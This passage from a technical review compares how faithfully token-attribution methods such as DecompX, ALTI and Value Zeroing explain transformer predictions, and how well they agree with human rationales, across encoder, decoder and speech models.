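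To test DecompX, Modarressi and colleagues replaced tokens with [MASK] instead of deleting them and averaged the fall in probability over different shares of masked tokens. DecompX scored highest on all four datasets (SST-2, MNLI, HateXplain and QNLI). On HateXplain it scored 0.612, against 0.469 for ALTI. On QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, it scored 0.453, against 0.381 for integrated gradients.

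Integrated gradients and gradient×input both beat ALTI on MNLI and QNLI, where the input is a pair of texts. Ferrando and colleagues had tested ALTI only on single texts. ALTI's lead over gradient methods therefore does not hold on every task.

DecompX was also good at identifying tokens the model didn't need. Keeping only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest in SST-2 sentences lowered BERT's accuracy of 92.89% by 2.64 percentage points. The drop was 7.34 points with the next-best decomposition method and 15.6 points with the best gradient method.

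### Where DecompX's advantage comes from

Modarressi and colleagues also removed parts of DecompX one at a time. On SST-2, leaving out the biases raised the score from 0.627 to 0.635, and leaving out the feed-forward networks lowered it to 0.494. Without the classification head, the score fell to 0.288, below those of both ALTI and GlobEnc.

The DecompX paper compares DecompX without its head to a version of GlobEnc that includes the feed-forward network, to isolate the effect of carrying vectors through the model instead of using rollout. DecompX without its head did better on MNLI (0.591 against 0.533), QNLI (0.380 against 0.354) and HateXplain (0.435 against 0.406), but worse on SST-2 (0.288 against 0.326). Carrying vectors through the model appears to help on three datasets, but it cannot explain full DecompX's large lead on SST-2.

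Without the classification head, DecompX cannot account for which parts of the final [CLS] vector affect the class score. It also loses the signs of the contributions, because it then measures them by vector length.

Methods that give signed scores have a large advantage in this test. Suppose three words contribute 3, −4 and 2 to the predicted class's logit, for a total of 1, and masking a word removes its contribution. A method that ranks words by absolute value masks the second word first, which raises the logit to 5. A method that uses the signs starts with the first word, which lowers the logit to −2.

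The gradient methods in the comparison also had unsigned scores, because the researchers used vector lengths. DecompX was the only method tested that could distinguish evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it. Some of its lead may therefore come from having signed scores, which gradient×input can also provide if one sums its components.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) developed none of these methods, so their paper, *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, provides an independent check. They needed reliable scores to study whether training a classifier on human explanations changes which words it uses. Using SST sentences and the BigBird-RoBERTa encoder, they tested attention weights, rollout, gradient×input, ALTI, and DecompX with and without its head. They measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, rescaled to make examples comparable.

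ALTI and both versions of DecompX did best, though Ferreira and colleagues did not test GlobEnc or Value Zeroing. This supports the earlier finding that ALTI is more faithful than rollout and gradient×input on sentiment analysis. But DecompX without its head scored 0.288 on BERT, which is hard to reconcile with its good result here. The models and measures differ, so the low score may not apply to other classifiers.

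### Inputs unlike the training data

When a test removes tokens, the probability can fall because the model has lost evidence, which is what the test is meant to measure, or because the altered text is unlike anything in the model's training data. Modarressi and colleagues replaced tokens with [MASK] to reduce the second effect, since BERT learned to fill in masked words during pre-training. But pre-training hides only about 15% of the tokens, the test hides many more, and a sentiment classifier normally learns from complete sentences.

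Removal tests can also favour methods that themselves alter the input. Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work that found this bias and attributed it to noise from unfamiliar texts.

One solution is to train a new model on the shortened texts. Modarressi and colleagues did this, keeping the top 20% of tokens for single texts and 40% for pairs. On SST-2, the new model scored 92.2 with DecompX's tokens, 88.3 with ALTI's, 72.4 with GlobEnc's and 64.6 with those from integrated gradients. DecompX led on every dataset, but on HateXplain it beat ALTI by only 66.3 to 64.7.

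With retraining, the test shows that the chosen tokens contain information about the label, but not that the original model used them. The selection itself can reveal the original model's prediction. For example, if a review calls a film "funny but slow" and the method keeps only "funny" when the original model predicts "positive", the retrained model can learn the label from which word was kept.

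### Decoder-only models

Huang and Chan tested Value Zeroing on Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their five datasets covered sentiment analysis, yes/no questions and open-ended writing. They compared Value Zeroing with last-layer attention, gradient methods and their own Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. They did not test rollout, GlobEnc, ALTI or DecompX.

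The test uses soft perturbation, which randomly sets input vectors to zero according to the tokens' scores. To measure sufficiency, it keeps each token's vector with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise sets it to zero. To measure comprehensiveness, it sets the vector to zero with that probability instead. The result depends on how much the model's probabilities for the next word change.

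Huang and Chan found that this procedure favours methods that give high scores overall. On IMDb movie reviews with Llama 8B, it kept an average of 80 words with random scores, 62 with Grad-ELLM and 8 with Value Zeroing. Random scores had a sufficiency of 0.132, against 0.032 for Value Zeroing, and did better than every other method except Grad-ELLM.

Their correction raises all of a method's scores for a text to the same power, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target. For example, taking square roots of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which raises the average from 0.37 to 0.53 and keeps the ranking. Huang and Chan repeated the test for targets from 5% to 95% and used the area under the resulting curve as the final score.

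After the correction, Value Zeroing beat random scores on sufficiency, by 0.495 to 0.427 on Llama 8B and 0.463 to 0.365 on Mistral. On comprehensiveness it was hardly distinguishable from random scores, with 0.766 against 0.779 on Llama and 0.516 against 0.499 on Mistral.

However, Value Zeroing's apparent failure on Llama comes from one dataset, the yes/no questions of BoolQ. Comprehensiveness can exceed 1, and the methods scored between 1.56 and 2.40 on BoolQ, so this dataset has a large effect on the average. Without it, Value Zeroing would average 0.57, ahead of Grad-ELLM at 0.55 and random scores at 0.50.

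Value Zeroing's averages were within 0.01 of last-layer attention's on both smaller models. On Llama 8B, Value Zeroing took about 45 seconds per IMDb review, while attention took 0.31 seconds. On Llama 70B, attention did better on sufficiency (0.619 against 0.593) and comprehensiveness (0.416 against 0.378).

Value Zeroing did better when Huang and Chan deleted tokens in order of their scores and measured how often the model's answer changed. It had the best average on Llama 8B, 0.286 against 0.231 for random scores, and came second to attention on Mistral. The deletion test uses only the ranking of the tokens, while soft perturbation also uses the size of the scores, so Value Zeroing may rank tokens well even if its scores work poorly as probabilities.

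Huang and Chan ran their main tests with what they call dynamic routing, in which the model recomputes its attention after each change to the input. They also tried fixed routing, which reuses the attention weights from the original text. Dynamic routing measures the full effect of losing a word, including shifts in attention to other words, while fixed routing mainly measures the loss of the information the word carried.

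Fixed routing is closer to what Value Zeroing, GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX measure, since all four hold attention fixed. Testing only with dynamic routing could penalize them for omitting an effect they aren't designed to measure. Under fixed routing, Value Zeroing's lead over random scores on sufficiency grew from 0.07 to 0.09 on Llama 8B, although gradient×input and two related methods still scored slightly higher.

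## Do the scores match what humans consider relevant?

Researchers use two standards of relevance. In some tests, grammar determines which word matters. For example, "The pictures of Martha" takes "do" and not "does" because "pictures" is plural. In others, people mark the words they think justify a label, such as "dull" in a negative film review. Grammar leaves less room for opinion, but both standards identify the words that should determine the answer, and a model may reach it another way.

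### Cue words in BERT

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also used its agreement sentences to check whether each measure picks out the cue word. It took the 4,276 sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, and used half for fine-tuning and half for testing. In "Jeffrey has not passed [MASK] museums", for example, the cue "museums" requires "these" rather than "this". BERT chose correctly 96% of the time before fine-tuning and 99% after, so it must nearly always pick up the grammatical number from somewhere in the sentence.

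The test takes each layer's local scores for [MASK], scales them to sum to one, and compares them with the position of the cue word using two measures. The dot product is the share of the total score that goes to the cue. Average precision depends only on how the tokens rank by score. For a single-token cue, average precision is one divided by the cue's rank, so a cue ranked third gets 1/3.

Value Zeroing aligned with the cue better than any other context-mixing measure, both before and after fine-tuning, and this also held in RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Raw attention did worse than random scores. Multiplying attention weights by vector lengths improved the alignment a great deal, but adding the residual connection and the first layer normalization made BERT appear to hardly use the cue.

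Part of that drop occurs because counting the residual connection lowers the cue's share of the score. Suppose half of what attention brings to [MASK] comes from the cue. A measure that ignores the residual gives the cue 50%. If a measure counts the residual, and the residual supplies 80% of the new vector, the cue gets 10% and ranks below [MASK] itself. The test therefore suits Value Zeroing, whose scores leave out the residual, better than GlobEnc and ALTI, whose scores include it.

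The test also put GlobEnc and ALTI at a disadvantage because it looked at single layers and so used them without rollout. Their developers meant them to be used with rollout, so the poor results are weak evidence about the quality of their global scores.

Some of the sentences also contain more than one clue. In "Many teenagers were helping [MASK]", the words "many", "teenagers" and "were" all point to "themselves" over "herself". A measure that credited "were" might describe BERT correctly and still lose points. Ferrando and colleagues left two BLiMP sets out of their cue-word study because many of the sentences had this problem. One of those sets was among the five used to test Value Zeroing.

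### Can a classifier read the number from [MASK]?

The same paper checked the alignment results with probing. For each layer, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell from the [MASK] vector whether the missing word was singular or plural. They correlated the classifier's performance with each measure's alignment across layers. In pre-trained BERT, the correlation was 0.65 for Value Zeroing, 0.52 for attention with vector lengths and −0.01 for both GlobEnc and ALTI. For gradient methods it ranged from −0.86 to −0.97, because these methods highlighted the cue only in early layers.

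A gradient taken at layer 10 measures how much the vector at the cue's position still affects the prediction from layer 10 onwards. Once information about grammatical number has reached [MASK], changing the cue's vector makes little difference. The cue's gradient score should therefore fall as number becomes easier to read from [MASK], so a gradient that works properly should show a strong negative correlation between the two. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* concludes that gradient methods are unreliable for analysing individual layers, but the gradient is misleading only if it is read as a measure of mixing within that layer.

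The positive correlation for Value Zeroing is also weaker evidence than it seems. The residual connection carries information already in the [MASK] representation forward to later layers, so the classifier's performance rises steadily with depth. A local score should be high only in the layers where the information arrives, but any measure that rises with depth would also correlate positively with the classifier's performance. Stronger evidence is that in fine-tuned BERT, the classifier improved sharply at layers 4 and 9, where Value Zeroing also showed stronger alignment.

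### Speech, competing cues and decoders

Developers of Value Zeroing co-wrote two later studies that combined cue words with direct interventions. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) used French words that sound alike but are spelled differently. "Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) are pronounced the same, so a speech recognizer has to rely on a cue such as the plural article "les". The study analysed 1,000 recordings that all five of its models had transcribed correctly.

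In two encoder-only models, Value Zeroing showed the cue contributing strongly in the middle layers. In Whisper, which has an encoder for the audio and a decoder that writes the text, the cue contributed little in most encoder layers. The cue's influence appeared in the decoder, which drew on the article it had already written. The researchers then silenced the cue in the audio. The encoder-only models lost much of their confidence in the right spelling, while Whisper lost little until the researchers also blanked out the written article. Value Zeroing had correctly given the spoken cue a low score where the model did not depend on it, which is better evidence than agreement with a grammatical expectation. But attention with vector lengths gave largely similar results, and the study did not include GlobEnc, ALTI or DecompX.

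When any one of several cues is enough to predict a word, grammar doesn't determine which cue is most relevant. In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) had BERT and GPT-2 predict a pronoun in Wikipedia biographies after two to six gender cues, such as a first name, "actor" and "he". Value Zeroing scores indicated that BERT drew mostly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. Attention rollout showed no clear pattern.

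To check this, Amirzadeh and colleagues replaced a cue's value vector with one from a text about a person of the opposite gender and measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell. The results mostly matched, except that when there were only two cues, GPT-2 depended more on the first, which makes sense because the second was usually a surname. But like Value Zeroing, this check changes value vectors and leaves attention in place, so it is less independent than silencing a word in a recording.

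Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit, which traces contributions to a word's logit, on GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM decoders with up to 1.5 billion parameters. It ranked the grammatical cue higher than gradient methods and single-token deletion did. A simpler version that ignored mixing in earlier layers did about as well overall, but ALTI-Logit was better when the cue was far from the predicted word, as it often is in subject-verb agreement. This supports tracking context mixing over long distances, though it is not a test of plain ALTI.

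### Human rationales for sentiment

In the broadest comparison of the measures' scores with human rationales, Ferreira and colleagues used the sentiment classifiers from their faithfulness test. Their main metric, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen token marked by humans scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores would get an AUC of 50%.

| Measure | SST-2 | Yelp-50 | Movies |
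|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 59.0 | 66.2 | not tested |
| DecompX with classification head | 58.5 | 59.5 | not tested |
| DecompX without classification head | 57.5 | 60.3 | not tested |
| Gradient×input | 50.7 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 51.9 | 70.0 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 37.1 | 49.6 |

On SST-2, rollout and top-layer attention tended to rank the words humans had marked below the other words, and gradient×input did no better than chance. ALTI's lead over DecompX on this dataset is smaller than the variation between training runs. DecompX's large advantage over ALTI in the masking tests therefore disappears when the methods are judged by agreement with humans.

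SST-2 annotators rated the sentiment of every phrase in each sentence's syntax tree, but did not mark which words were reasons for the label. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) derived rationales from these ratings by including a phrase if its rating is stronger than that of any smaller phrase inside it. For example, if "good" has a rating of 1 and "very good" a rating of 2, "very good" is included. The rationales cover about a third of the words and include strong phrases that go against the label.

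The other two datasets test the same classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of text. Yelp-50 consists of 50 business reviews with rationales that a Llama model drafted and the researchers corrected. Movies contains full-length film reviews, and its annotators did not have to mark all the evidence. These reviews average nearly 800 tokens, too long for ALTI and DecompX to process with the available memory and time. Top-layer attention did best of the three remaining measures on Movies but worse than chance on SST-2, so a ranking from one dataset may not carry over to another.

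There is little comparable evidence for other tasks. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) collected human annotations for next-word prediction and included attention rollout among its baselines, but it predates the four newer measures. In clinical coding, which assigns standard diagnosis codes to medical records, *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) describes a dataset in which people marked the evidence for each code. The dataset could support similar tests if the measures can be applied to documents as long as these records.

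### Training a model to agree with people

Ferreira and colleagues also trained classifiers to produce human-like scores. In one version, they added a penalty for any difference between a chosen measure's scores and the human rationale, which training balanced against classification. In a stricter version, they forced the difference below a fixed limit. The table shows agreement with the SST-2 rationales after training.

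| Measure | Ordinary training | Attention rewarded | Attention forced | Rollout forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 87.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 89.1 |
| Gradient×input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| DecompX with head | 58.5 | 58.4 | 57.6 | 76.9 |
| DecompX without head | 57.5 | 57.8 | 56.8 | 81.3 |

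Rewarding human-like attention in the top layer more than doubled that score but left the scores for DecompX, rollout and gradient×input unchanged. The reward changed which positions the last layer attended to, but apparently not which words the model used. The last layer's input vectors are already mixed, so the model can attend to the position of "great" and still draw on other words.

Human-like rollout scores are harder to produce in this way because rollout involves every layer. Merely rewarding such scores had almost no effect on them (28.7). Forcing them also raised all the other measures, but the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on the SST-2 test set and by about two points on Yelp. The retrained classifier seems to rely more on the marked words, because several measures moved together, but the researchers did not repeat their token-removal tests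 on the retrained models.

ALTI falls between these cases. Its score rose somewhat when training targeted only top-layer attention, and reached 78.2 in a model trained only to produce human-like attention and not to classify. DecompX without its head scored 53.0 on the same model. ALTI's score may therefore be easier to raise by rearranging attention, although ALTI could also be detecting a change in the representations that DecompX misses. Both measures were too slow and needed too much memory to use during training, so it is unknown whether a model could learn to produce human-like ALTI or DecompX scores directly.

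### Right answers for unmarked reasons

The basic objection to judging scores by human agreement is that a model may be right for reasons that people did not mark. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, found many such cases in English-to-French translations. To translate "they", a model has to choose between "ils" and "elles", and the noun that decides the gender may be in an earlier sentence. Their largest bilingual model chose correctly in 83% of the test translations. It needed the earlier context in only 58%, and in the other 25% it was right without it, for instance because it used the masculine by default. In those cases annotators would still mark the noun as the cue, so a measure that correctly gave it a low score would be penalized.

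Models also use words that annotators wouldn't think to mark. Sarti and colleagues describe a translation in which the match score "26-00" became "26:00". The time "10:00" in the previous sentence probably caused this, since the model wrote only "26" when that sentence was removed.

People's rationales can also leave out words a model needs. When Carton and colleagues gave RoBERTa only the words that annotators had marked, its predictions often changed. In one fact-checking example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the annotators marked the date in the evidence but not the album's title. On five of six datasets, the marked words preserved RoBERTa's predictions less well than they preserved the predictions of much simpler models. On SST, the source of the rationales that Ferreira and colleagues used, RoBERTa was less accurate with the rationale alone than with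 the full sentence.

High agreement can be just as misleading. Ferreira and colleagues trained some models only to produce human-like rollout scores, not to classify reviews. On these models, ALTI's agreement with the rationales was 88.2 and that of DecompX with its head was 77.1, both far higher than on the working sentiment classifier.
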